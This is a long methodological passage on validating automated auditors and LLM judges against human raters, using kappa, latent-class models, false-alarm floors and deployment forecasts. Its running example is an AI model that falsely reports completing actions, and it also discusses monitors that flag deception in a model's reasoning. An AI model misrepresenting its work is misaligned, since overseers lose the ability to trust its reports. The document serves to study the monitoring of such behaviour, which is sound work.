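Making raters choose between yes and no hides whether they would also accept the other answer. Suppose 100 careful people read the "double-checked" transcript. Twenty think only yes is defensible, 40 think only no is, and 40 would accept either. If those last 40 all choose no, the form records 20% yes, although 60% consider yes reasonable. A group in which 20 people accept only yes and 80 accept only no gives the same result. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't in general distinguish such groups, even if nobody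 makes a mistake. They recommend letting people select every reasonable label, or adding a "maybe" for when both yes and no are reasonable. The "cannot tell" option in the running example covers missing evidence, so the developer would need a separate option for "either is defensible".

The loss can also distort the choice of an auditor. If people tend to answer no when both answers seem acceptable, and an auditor tends to answer yes, the two will often disagree even though they accept the same answers. In an early version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues found that the usual way of choosing a judge for toxic comments could select one that performed 34% worse than the best alternative. But the comments had only forced-choice ratings, so the researchers had to assume how many raters would also have accepted "toxic".

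Another response is to stop measuring the category. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) set a minimum raw agreement of 75% before collecting any labels, and reports any category below it as "not measurable" instead of giving it a wide confidence interval. The rule is sensible if people may not share a concept at all, but the 75% minimum would exclude almost nothing when the behaviour is as rare as the one in the running example.

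### Estimating errors without a reference label

Latent-class methods instead treat the true label of each transcript as unobserved and estimate it together with each rater's error rates. Dawid and Skene published the best-known version in 1979. With only two possible labels, it reduces to a model that Hui and Walter described in 1980, according to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020).

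For yes-or-no labels, the model estimates the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. With two raters, there are five unknowns, but the two-by-two table of their labels has only three independent numbers (four counts with a known total), so many combinations of values fit it equally well. With a third rater, there are seven unknowns and eight possible vote patterns, which give seven independent numbers. Hui and Walter's solution for two raters is to use two pools with different base rates, which gives six unknowns and six independent numbers if each rater's error rates are the same in both pools.

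A program usually fits the model by starting with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimating each rater's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to calculate how likely each transcript is to be positive, re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

Suppose two raters each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, their errors are independent, and the base rate is 3%. If both say yes, the probability that the transcript is positive is 98%. If they split, a simple vote would be a tie, but the probability is only 20%, because most transcripts are negative and even careful raters produce some false alarms.

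The votes alone also can't show which group is the positive one. A base rate of 97% with raters who are usually wrong would fit the votes as well as a base rate of 3% with raters who are usually right, so the model needs the assumption that raters say yes more often to positives than to negatives.

The model mainly assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is given. If so, any agreement beyond chance comes from the raters responding to the true label, and the model can estimate a rater's accuracy from how often that rater agrees with the others. If the raters share a source of error, the model counts the resulting agreement as accuracy.

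### When every rater follows the same cue

Suppose 24 of the 400 transcripts contain a false report, and two people and the auditor label all of them. In 12, the log shows a plain error message, and each rater independently recognises 80% of these. In the other 12, the log prints "Done" although the step failed, and all three raters label the transcript as clean. The votes on those 12 look like the votes on transcripts without a false report, so the model would estimate a base rate of about 3% and a sensitivity of about 80%, when the true figures are 6% and 40%. More transcripts wouldn't help, because no method that uses only the votes can distinguish the two situations.

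*Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) describes a study by Matz and colleagues in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and scored romantic attraction. The researchers knew which couples had later exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human raters' scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both treated negation as a sign of rejection, although in these conversations it weakly predicted attraction. Pita cautions that this is a single study and concerns prediction, not labelling. Still, a latent-class model fitted only to the scores could not have revealed the mistake.

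Language models may be especially prone to sharing errors because their training data overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how the two sentences in a pair relate, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main set, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the panel worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel was right on 72% of items, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent, and established methods of combining votes, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of such gaps. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings, and the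 figures may not apply to transcripts.

Some newer methods relax the independence assumption. *CARE* (2026) allows for other hidden factors that influence several judges at once. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) allows judges and the labels used to check them to share one source of error, but it still assumes that the judges' remaining errors are uncorrelated, and calls this assumption the fragile part. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops independence altogether, so in general it can give only a range of possible values. When nobody can defend independence, reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single value.

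Latent-class estimation is most useful when many people each label part of a large pool and the developer wants to find the careless ones. It suits the running example poorly because there are only about a dozen positives, and the third rater would have to be the auditor, which would then help set the labels it is scored against. The developer would learn more by checking some of the assistant's claims against evidence outside the transcript, such as whether the uploaded file exists.

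### Agreement on the wrong behaviour

Raters can also agree because the definition directs them to something easier to recognise than the behaviour. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers at UCLA who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to achieve high agreement. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

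Kraus and Kroll conclude that definitions of subjective concepts should stay loose and rely on people's existing understanding of them. This would probably lower agreement, and it suits a label like "manipulative" better than the running example, where the log answers most questions. But an overly strict definition can cause problems there too. To end the disputes, the developer could rule that a transcript is positive only if the log contains an error message. The raters would then agree almost perfectly, but they would miss every action that the assistant reported and never attempted.

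Pita proposes breaking a label into parts, requiring a quotation for each, and combining the answers by a stated rule. For the running example, a rater would quote the message that reports an action, name the action, and quote the log entries that show what happened to it. The label is yes if the report exists and the log shows that the assistant didn't complete the action. When raters disagree, the developer can see whether they quoted different messages or read the same log entry differently. This method takes longer, and *Trusting sovereign language models as scientific instruments* (2026), a follow-up, acknowledges that it doesn't establish that the labels predict outside outcomes or hold up in other populations.

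A more direct test is to construct cases in which the cue suggests the wrong answer about the behaviour. Pita cites an experiment by McCoy and colleagues, who suspected that language models judged whether one sentence follows from another by checking how many words they share. On sentence pairs built so that this shortcut gave the wrong answer, accuracy fell below 10%, far worse than guessing. The developer could do the same with a few dozen edited transcripts, including some in which the log prints "Done" after a failed step and others in which an error message appears but a later retry succeeds. Because the developer made the edits, it knows the right answers and can see whether the two people and the auditor are judging the assistant's actions or the wording of the log.

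## How to test the automated auditor against the humans

After adjudication, each of the 400 transcripts in the running example has one reference label, and 12 of them are positive. The developer can now look at the auditor's verdicts on the same transcripts. These counts are invented:

| | Reference label: yes | Reference label: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auditor: yes** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Auditor: no** | 4 | 384 | 388 |
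| **Total** | 12 | 388 | 400 |

Raw agreement is 392/400, or 0.98, chance agreement is 0.942, and kappa is 0.66. The auditor's sensitivity is 8/12, or 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.39 to 0.86. Its specificity is 384/388, or 0.990, with an interval of about 0.974 to 0.996. Its precision is also 8/12, because it made as many false alarms as misses.

Even with a specificity of 0.990, the auditor would wrongly flag about 100 of the roughly 9,700 negative transcripts in the set of 10,000. These errors would make up a third of its 300 flags.

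### A higher kappa and a third of cases missed

The auditor misses a third of the false reports, even though its kappa of 0.66 is higher than the 0.60 between the two people. This is possible because 0.60 is not a demanding standard. For a rare behaviour, kappa is close to positive agreement, which is 0.67 for the auditor and 0.62 for the two people. When one person labelled a transcript "yes", the other disagreed 38% of the time.

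The gap between 0.66 and 0.60 is also too small to mean much. Only 16 transcripts have a yes from the auditor or the reference label, and the interval for the auditor's positive agreement runs from about 0.44 to 0.84.

A bigger problem is that the two kappas don't measure the same thing. The 0.60 compares one person with another, so both sides of the comparison contain one person's slips. The 0.66 compares the auditor with a label from which adjudication has removed many of those slips. To compare like with like, the developer can score each person against the reference label too. The adjudication results from the ten disputed transcripts give these figures:

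| | Positives caught, of 12 | False alarms | Kappa with the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 11 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Second rater | 9 | 3 | 0.74 |
| Auditor | 8 | 4 | 0.66 |

Now the auditor comes last. This comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because any label both people agreed on became the reference, including any mistakes they shared. But it shows that "0.66 against 0.60" does not mean the auditor is a better reader than either person.

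The other fair comparison is between the auditor and each person's original labels. Suppose the auditor flagged 7 of the 8 transcripts both people had labelled positive. Its other correct flag was on a failed upload that only the first rater had noticed, and its 4 false alarms were on transcripts both people had labelled clean. Its kappa is then 0.60 with the first rater and 0.57 with the second, while the two people have 0.60 with each other. The auditor would still miss a third of the false reports, even though the developer could truthfully write that it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

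### "As well as they agree with each other"

Many papers claim that an automated judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, usually as the main argument for trusting the judge. With yes-or-no labels, this comparison favours the judge. When two people disagree on a transcript, their agreement on it is zero, but the judge always matches one of them, so its average agreement with them is one half.

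Suppose two people disagree on a share *d* of transcripts, and the auditor contradicts both of them on a share *e*. The auditor's average rate of disagreement with a person is d/2 + e, which equals the people's rate of disagreement with each other when e = d/2. In the running example, the two people disagree on 10 transcripts, so the auditor can contradict both of them on 5 others and still match their raw agreement of 97.5% on average. It contradicted both on 5, with one miss and four false alarms. An auditor that missed 5 of the 8 unanimous positives and raised no false alarms on transcripts that both people had called clean would have the same average.

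On the 90 responses from *EUDAIMONIA* discussed earlier, the judge had a pooled kappa of 0.71 with the annotators, who had 0.76 with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as they are with one another, but does not say how the 90 responses were chosen. A second study used 180 new responses, 20 for each of nine rules that a chatbot should follow, such as not flattering the user. In that study, the judge had a kappa of 0.65 with the annotators, who had 0.73 with each other.

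In the second study, the annotators agreed on 156 of the 180 responses, and the judge contradicted both of them on 20 of those. Because the judge gets half credit on each of the 24 disputed responses, it could have contradicted both annotators 12 times and still matched their agreement with each other. It therefore did slightly worse than a typical annotator.

The average also hides large differences between the rules. On flattery, the annotators agreed on 18 of 20 responses, and the judge contradicted both of them on 5 of those 18. On artificially human speech, such as deliberate hesitations, they agreed on only 15 of 20, and the judge contradicted both on one of those. In raw agreement, the judge therefore matched individual annotators much less often than they matched each other on flattery (70% against 90%), but more often on human speech (82.5% against 75%). Twenty responses per rule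 is a small sample, but a developer measuring flattery should not rely on the pooled result.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether telling a model to maximise profit makes it more likely to dismiss ambiguous safety warnings in company documents. A panel of three language models judged the outputs by majority vote. Two people then labelled a random sample of 100 outputs, balanced across the experimental conditions and the three documents. An output counted as permissive if it accepted a reassuring explanation and did not raise the issue. On this label, the panel's kappa was 0.71 with one person and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.68 between the two people.

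A kappa of 0.68 measured on 100 outputs is uncertain by at least 0.14 in either direction, so these values don't show that the panel is better than a person. On the original three-way label (conservative, neutral or permissive), the people agreed with each other on 76 outputs, while the panel agreed with the first person on 76 and the second on 90. Of the 24 outputs on which the people disagreed, the panel must therefore have agreed with the second person on between 14 and 19 and with the first on at most 5. The panel had roughly the second person's standard. Whether that is good depends on which person was right. One annotator had expertise in safety and compliance, according to So, but the paper does not identify which.

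*MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional work such as reading blueprints and preparing reports, uses an automated grader that checks each piece of work against a list of criteria. Three experts independently graded one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. The grader agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criterion judgements, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. The researchers kept only important criteria and removed some redundant passing ones to keep passes and failures balanced.

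The paper describes this as matching 96.4% of human agreement. The result looks worse when measured by disagreement. The grader disagreed with an expert on 3.8% of judgements, about 19 times as often as the experts disagreed with each other (0.2%). The experts were nearly unanimous because the criteria specify things like the expected value and its tolerance. When people agree this closely, almost every disagreement between grader and expert is the grader's mistake, so the test is much more informative than one where people often disagree.

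| Study | Sample | How it was drawn | Auditor with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EUDAIMONIA*, first study | 90 responses | Not stated | Kappa 0.71 | Kappa 0.76 |
| *EUDAIMONIA*, second study | 180 responses | 20 for each of nine rules | Kappa 0.65 | Kappa 0.73 |
| So | 100 outputs | Random, balanced across conditions and documents | Kappa 0.71 and 0.81 | Kappa 0.68 |
| Singh and colleagues | Criteria from 50 tasks | Trimmed to a balanced pass/fail mix | 96.2% raw | 99.8% raw |

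None of these is a simple random sample of a pool in which the behaviour is rare, so the developer can't compare its own 0.66 with any of the kappas. The proportion of failures in a sample affects other figures too. The *MKA* grader wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts had failed, and wrongly failed 2.1% of those they had passed. About a third of the criteria in the sample were failures, so roughly 96% of the grader's "fail" verdicts were correct. If only 3% of criteria were failures and the grader's error rates stayed the same, about 58% of its "fail" verdicts would be correct.

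### Why human agreement is not a ceiling

An automated auditor can agree with people more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer mistakes than they do. Researchers, including Singh and colleagues, often assume this is impossible and so call the agreement between people a ceiling. The two raters in the earlier calculation each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98, and their errors are unrelated. At a base rate of 3%, their kappa with each other is 0.43, but an auditor that was right about every transcript would have a kappa of 0.64 with each of them.

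So an auditor whose agreement with these raters is 0.43 has not reached a limit, and may be about as error-prone as one of them. An auditor's agreement with a consensus of several people can exceed the agreement between individuals by even more, as the judge's did in *The Collaboration Tax*.

An auditor can also score well by repeating people's mistakes. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a misleading log, that the human labellers and the auditor all missed another 12 false reports. The auditor's true sensitivity is then 8/24, or 33%. Suppose also that a second auditor gives the same answers, except that it correctly flags 6 of the 12. Its true sensitivity is 58%, but a developer who chose by kappa would keep the first auditor, because the 6 extra catches count as false alarms under the reference label and give the second auditor a kappa of 0.52, compared with 0.66 for the first.

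Transcripts on which the auditor and the reference label differ are worth rereading. But if the developer corrects only those labels, every correction raises the auditor's score, and any mistakes the auditor shares with the human labellers stay hidden. The batch should therefore include some transcripts on which everyone agreed, and the reader should not know which they are. Hiding the auditor's verdict also keeps it from influencing the reader's judgment.

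### Three ways to flatter the auditor

Some studies drop the transcripts that human labellers disagree on and score the auditor only on the rest. This makes sense if the disputed transcripts have no correct answer, but it also removes hard cases that do have one. In the running example, excluding the 10 disputed transcripts removes 4 of the 12 positives. The auditor caught 7 of the remaining 8, so its sensitivity rises from 67% to 88% and its kappa from 0.66 to 0.73.

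Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hippo*, a system that lets AI agents learn from past attempts, used a judge to find attempts that a web benchmark had accepted as successful but that had succeeded by luck. In many of these, the agent had returned no answer at all. Two people labelled 200 accepted attempts and agreed on 195. The researchers removed the five disagreements and one inconclusive case, then compared the judge with the people on the remaining 194:

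| | People: lucky | People: genuine |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: lucky** | 86 | 8 |
| **Judge: genuine** | 3 | 97 |

The judge agreed with the people on 94.3% of these attempts, with a kappa of 0.89. Removing 6 of the 200 attempts barely affects the kappa, but the counts show that all six came from the 100 that the judge had flagged as lucky. The published precision is 86/94, or 91.5%. It would be 86% if none of the six was really a lucky success.

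**Balancing the sample on the auditor's verdict.** Song and colleagues also chose their 200 attempts so that the judge had labelled half lucky and half genuine. In the full pool, it had flagged only 412 of 7,937 accepted attempts as lucky, about 5%. Like the half-and-half sample described earlier, this balanced sample makes misses look much rarer than they are. In the table above, the judge appears to have caught 86 of 89 lucky successes, or 97%.

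The paper gives enough detail to correct most of this. The audit took 20 flagged and 20 unflagged attempts from each of five websites, and the paper reports how many attempts of each kind were in the pool. If each audited attempt is weighted by the number of attempts it represents, the judge caught about 369 lucky successes and missed about 186, a sensitivity of about 66%. The same weighting lowers kappa from 0.89 to about 0.75.

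These estimates are rough because they rest on three observed misses. One more miss on GitLab, where each audited genuine label represents 100 attempts, would lower the sensitivity to 56%. The estimates also don't account for the audit taking equal numbers from four agent models. Song and colleagues say that their figures describe the audit sample and don't correct for its design. Someone who saw only the kappa of 0.89 would probably expect far fewer misses.

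**Tuning the prompt on the validation sample.** To fix the 4 misses and 4 false alarms in the table, the developer could add a sentence about failed uploads to the auditor's prompt, rerun the auditor on the same 400 transcripts, and report the improved score. The new sentence might improve the auditor in general, or it might help only with those transcripts.

Choosing between prompts has the same effect, even if nobody writes a prompt for specific transcripts. Suppose the developer tries ten prompts, each of which catches two thirds of false reports in the long run, and their misses are independent. There is an 86% chance that at least one prompt catches 10 or more of the 12 positives. The developer would then report a sensitivity of 83% or higher for a prompt whose true sensitivity is 67%. Different prompts for the same model tend to miss the same cases, so the inflation would usually be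 smaller, but with only 12 positives it could still be large.

The solution is to revise the prompt on one set of transcripts, freeze it, and test it once on another, as Mohl and colleagues did with their scanners. Because the behaviour is rare, splitting the 400 randomly sampled transcripts in half would leave only about six positives in each set. It is better to tune the prompt on other transcripts, including flagged ones and constructed cases, and keep all 400 for the final test.

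### The alternative annotator test

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test that compares an auditor with individual people. They argue that ordinary agreement figures provide no rule for deciding whether a model can replace an annotator. Their test leaves out one person at a time and needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items.

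For yes-or-no labels, the test leaves out one human labeller at a time. For each transcript, it calculates the share of the remaining labellers who agree with the auditor, and the share who agree with the person left out. It then calculates the share of transcripts on which the auditor's agreement is at least as high as the person's, and the share on which the person's is at least as high as the auditor's. A tie counts towards both.

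The auditor beats a person if its share is significantly larger than the person's share minus an allowance called epsilon. Because human labels cost more, the allowance lets an auditor win even if it is slightly worse. The procedure runs one test per person, so it corrects for multiple tests. If the auditor beats at least half of the people, Calderon and colleagues consider it justified to use the auditor in place of a human annotator.

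Leaving one person out fixes the problem in the earlier comparison against the reference label, since nobody is scored against a label they helped to set. The test also requires a decision rule set in advance, including how much worse than a person the auditor may be. In experiments with six language models and four prompting techniques, at least one combination passed on nine of ten datasets. This result reflects the best of several attempts, so it doesn't imply that a typical auditor would pass.

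The basic version has a serious weakness for rare behaviours, because an auditor that never flags anything can pass. Suppose a third person also labels the 400 transcripts in the running example. Whenever the excluded person said no, this auditor ties with them because it gave the same answer. When the excluded person said yes, they do better than the auditor only if both of the others also said yes. The first two people had just 8 positives in common, so this can happen on at most 8 of the 400 transcripts, or 2%. With an allowance of 0.1, the auditor would easily beat all three people.

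Calderon and colleagues propose a modified procedure for imbalanced labels, and the developer would need that or a similar one. The developer could also set the allowance far below the base rate, but then a sample of 50 to 100 transcripts, with two or three positives, would be too small to support any conclusion.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one of those labels with the model's. The model passes if the mixed group's agreement is not meaningfully worse than the all-human group's. In its experiments on real data, models passed in about half of the set-ups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. If the measure of agreement corrects for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does, and the sample contains enough positives, an auditor that never flags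 anything would lower the mixed group's agreement and should fail.

*AltRA-Test* reports that about 100 items are often enough, but in the running example, 100 random transcripts would contain about three false reports. Because both tests use human labels as the standard, neither can detect a mistake that the labellers and the auditor both make.

### Testing the output that produces the firing rate

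These comparisons all assume that the developer tests the same verdict it counts in the firing rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a system where this was not true. The three studied their own company's product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using simulated conversations for a coffee brand in Singapore. The system's automated quality gate flagged none of the conversations in a batch of 100, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same batch. Problems in other batches included items the agent had added to the cart by mistake.

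The gate caught none of the 23 defects, but this doesn't show how many the language model judge detected. The judge scored each conversation for how well the agent understood the request, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its answers. The gate did not use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a fixed rule.

Zhang and colleagues separately examined the judge's output on 220 conversations. The judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them, and the gate had failed none. Of these notes, 114 concerned the order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The scoring form had no category for either, and in 113 of these cases the judge had marked the conversation down for brand voice.

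The paper concludes that the judge often detected the defects but the rest of the system discarded its findings. The first claim is less certain than the second. The researchers sorted the notes by keyword and did not check each one against a human label, so the 125 notes can't be used to calculate the judge's sensitivity or precision. Some of the notes may also be false alarms. When two people labelled 80 conversations from the same project without seeing the judge's output, they found defects in 15 and 9 of them (19% and 11%), while the judge had written notes on 57% of its 220. The two sets of conversations may have differed, but the gap is large.

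The people also missed defects. They agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations, with a kappa of 0.61, and in 7 of the 8 disagreements one person had found a genuine defect that the other had overlooked. Only one analyst reviewed the batch of 100, so the total of 23 defects is more likely to be too low than too high. This total counts defects rather than conversations, and one conversation can contain several defects and the same defect can recur, so "0 of 23" is not a sensitivity like the one in the running example.

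In the example, the same mismatch could arise if the auditor wrote a correct explanation but a separate step turned it into a yes or no, or if the developer validated a cut-off of 7 and then counted only scores of 9 or 10. The developer should therefore take the auditor's 400 verdicts from the same output, at the same cut-off, that produced the 300 flags. Otherwise, the table's sensitivity and specificity don't apply to those flags, and the developer can't use them to correct the firing rate.

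## What a firing rate can and cannot support

The auditor in the running example fires on 3% of 10,000 transcripts. Disagreements among human labellers, disagreements between the auditor and the labellers, and false alarms each limit what the developer can conclude from that rate.

### Disputes between the human raters

Both raters said yes to 8 of the 400 transcripts (2.0%), and at least one said yes to 18 (4.5%). If only the ten disputed labels can change, the final human rate in the sample will be between 2.0% and 4.5%. In a pool of 10,000 transcripts, that range would correspond to between 200 and 450 yes labels.

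An auditor cannot narrow the range of 2.0% to 4.5%, because its firing rate doesn't show which reading of the definition is right. A rate of 2.0% might match the strict reading, and 4.5% the lenient one. More labels would reduce the sampling error, but the range would remain as long as the two labellers disagree on 2.5% of transcripts.

The width of the range always equals the share of transcripts on which the raters disagree. Even at 97.5% raw agreement, the range is 2.5 percentage points wide, which is nearly as large as the rate the developer wants to measure. If the behaviour occurred in 40% of transcripts, the same width would hardly matter.

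The adjudicated rate of 3.0% also depends on the rulings about early and passed-on reports, so a developer who publishes it should publish those rulings too.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) describes a case with far larger disputes. The researchers built Lita, an AI companion that chatted with nine colleagues for about a month and stored observations about itself. Lita's software was supposed to merge new observations with redundant stored ones, but it never did, because it compared entries by splitting them at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. To estimate how many merges a working version would have made, the researchers replayed all 184 entries with GPT-4o judging redundancy, and 47 (25.5%) merged.

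Two members of the research team then labelled 100 pairs of entries without seeing the judge's answers. One called 36 pairs redundant and the other 24, but they had only 9 of these pairs in common, and their kappa was 0.02. The researchers measured the judge's errors against three different human references and used each set of error rates to adjust the replay:

| Whose labels count as correct | Estimated share of entries merged | 95% interval |
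|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 25.5% | |
| Both coders, on the 58 pairs where they agreed | 37.5% | 22.0% to 55.7% |
| Second coder alone | 52.2% | 39.1% to 60.9% |
| First coder alone | 63.0% | 53.3% to 69.0% |

The estimate rises from a quarter to over a third or to more than half, depending on whose labels count as correct. It rises because the judge rejects 93% of all pairs, so even a small share of wrong rejections adds many merges. The two coders agreed that 2 of the 41 rejected pairs in the consensus set were redundant. Errors on individual pairs also accumulate, because a new entry merges if it matches any stored entry.

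The adjusted figures are rough. The consensus interval includes the judge's own 25.5%, and that row assumes the judge errs as often on the 42 disputed pairs as on the others. Ikeda and Ishikawa keep the judge's labels as their measure and use the human labels as a check on it. But with a kappa of 0.02, the human labels hardly give a stable rate to check against. Rewriting the question and labelling again would probably help more than any adjustment, though Ikeda and Ishikawa did not test a different instruction. The judge was unstable too. On the same 398 pairs, it called 5.8% redundant with a Japanese prompt and 0.3% with an English translation.

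### Disagreement between the auditor and people

If a developer publishes only a firing rate and a raw agreement figure, such as "the auditor fired on 3% of transcripts and agreed with human labels on 98%", readers can still calculate upper and lower limits on the rate at which the human labellers flagged transcripts.

Write *f* for the firing rate, *h* for the human rate and *d* for the share of transcripts on which the auditor and the reference label disagree. If TP, FP and FN are shares of all transcripts, the two-by-two table gives

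f = TP + FP

h = TP + FN

d = FP + FN

Subtracting the first line from the second gives h = f − FP + FN. The third line gives FN = d − FP, so

h = f + d − 2 × FP

FP can't be negative, so *h* is at most f + d. FP also can't be larger than *f*, because every false alarm is a flag, or larger than *d*, because every false alarm is a disagreement. If FP equals the smaller of the two, *h* is the difference between *f* and *d*. Therefore

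|f − d| ≤ h ≤ f + d

With f = 3% and d = 2%, the human rate is between 1% and 5%. In a sample of 400, these rates give 12 flags and 8 disagreements. If all 8 disagreements are misses, people found 20 positives (5%). If all 8 are false alarms, people found 4 (1%). In the developer's table, 4 are misses and 4 are false alarms, so they cancel out and the human rate is 3%. Readers who know only the 98% agreement rate can't tell which of these happened.

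The lower limit is most useful when the disagreement is larger than the firing rate. Suppose an auditor fires on 0.1% of transcripts and disagrees with people on 2%. At most 0.1% of transcripts can be false alarms, so at least 1.9% are misses, and the human rate is between 1.9% and 2.1%. People therefore find the behaviour about twenty times as often as the auditor does, even though the two agree on 98% of transcripts.

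The bound holds only if *f* and *d* describe the same pool, so a disagreement rate from a balanced sample must be weighted first. The estimate of *d* is also uncertain. With 8 disagreements in 400, its 95% interval is about 1.0% to 3.9%, which widens the limits on the human rate to 0% and 6.9%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the company's safety tests of that model, describes an automated grader with web access that checked factual claims in ChatGPT's answers. People who checked the claims independently agreed with the grader on 75% of them. With disagreement on the other 25%, the share of claims that people marked as wrong could differ from the grader's by up to 25 percentage points. If such a grader marked 30% of claims as wrong, people might mark anywhere from 5% to 55%.

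OpenAI also inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than people did. If most of the disagreements are errors that people missed, the human rate is well below the grader's rate, and the grader's may be closer to the true rate. This finding is evidence about the direction of the disagreement, but it can't be used to narrow the range without counts.

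### The false-alarm floor

An auditor's flags are either correct or false alarms. Correct flags make up a share of all transcripts equal to the sensitivity times the base rate. False alarms make up a share equal to the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity) times the share of clean transcripts. Adding the two gives

firing rate = sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

In the running example, the firing rate is 0.667 × 0.03 + 0.0103 × 0.97 = 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The developer measured both error rates against the reference labels, so "base rate" here means the rate according to those labels.

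If the base rate falls, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second stays close to the false-alarm rate. For 10,000 transcripts and an auditor with the example's error rates:

| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Firing rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 200 | 100 | 3.0% | 67% |
| 1% | 67 | 102 | 1.7% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 103 | 1.1% | 6% |
| 0 | 0 | 103 | 1.0% | 0% |

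This auditor would fire on about 1% of transcripts from an assistant that never made a false report. If a new version of the assistant made false reports one thirtieth as often, the firing rate would fall only from 3.0% to 1.1%, and 94% of the flags on the new version would be wrong.

The developer has only a rough estimate of this floor, based on 4 false alarms among 388 clean transcripts. The 95% interval for that rate, 0.4% to 2.6%, implies that between about 40 and 250 of the 300 flags are false alarms. The 12 flagged transcripts in the sample provide more direct evidence, because people confirmed 8 of them. The interval for that precision, 39% to 86%, implies between about 40 and 180 false alarms. By either estimate, false alarms could account for anything from a small part of the 3% to most of it.

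The equation also sets upper limits on the false-alarm rate and the base rate. Neither term can exceed the firing rate, so an auditor that fires on 3% of transcripts can't have a false-alarm rate much above 3% on that pool. The base rate can't exceed the firing rate divided by the sensitivity, which is 4.5% if the sensitivity is 0.67, however many of the flags are false alarms.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

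The floor matters most for the very low rates that developers report from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, published in June 2026 by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a way to estimate, before release, how often a new model will misbehave. The researchers take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and automated graders running on GPT-5 Thinking label it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

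For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the rates in real traffic ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 assistant turns (a turn is one reply). Suppose that a grader wrongly fires on 0.01% of clean turns, which is a specificity of 99.99%. That alone adds 10 flags per 100,000:

| Category | Forecast per 100,000 | Measured after release | Share that 10 false alarms would supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 3% |
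| Misrepresenting work completion | 281.2 | 259.1 | 4% |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 26% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 63% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 88% |
| Stating that it is in an evaluation | 2.7 | 2.2 | Not possible |

The second row is close to the behaviour in the running example, and 10 false alarms per 100,000 turns would hardly affect it. But in 5 of the 20 categories, the measured rate is between 10 and 20 per 100,000, so that many false alarms would account for more than half of it. Another five categories have rates below 10 per 100,000. Their graders must have a false-alarm rate below 0.01% on this traffic, or they would have fired more often. That specificity is far better than the running example's auditor has, but it doesn't show that the flags are correct, since a grader that fires on 2.2 turns per 100,000 could be wrong every time.

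To show that the auditor's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, people would have to label about 30,000 randomly chosen clean turns and find that the auditor flagged none of them. Labelling only the flagged turns would take much less work, and would give the auditor's precision but not its sensitivity. At a firing rate of 2.2 per 100,000 turns, a sample of 700,000 contains about 15 flagged turns, and two people could label all of them in a day.

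These rates are per turn. A behaviour that occurs in 322 of 100,000 turns would affect about 3% of ten-turn conversations if each turn carried the same independent risk. The rates also cover only part of OpenAI's traffic, because Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, the API, the Codex coding agent and conversations with attached files.

### What OpenAI has published about its graders

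Williams and colleagues say the method requires accurate graders. They say they reused graders "previously validated" for OpenAI's system cards, and cite the GPT-5 card. In that card, OpenAI reported that a monitor reading GPT-5 Thinking's reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1% of the model's responses in a set of conversations meant to represent real use. On an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%.

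The monitor's 81% precision depends on how common deception was in the dataset, so it does not show that 81% of the flags in real use were correct. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 conversations in the dataset were deceptive. The monitor would catch 84 of them, and a precision of 81% implies about 20 false alarms among the other 900, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. That is higher than the 2.1% of responses that the monitor flagged in representative traffic, correctly or not. So either deceptive conversations made up less than about a tenth of the dataset, or its honest conversations were harder to judge than ordinary ones.

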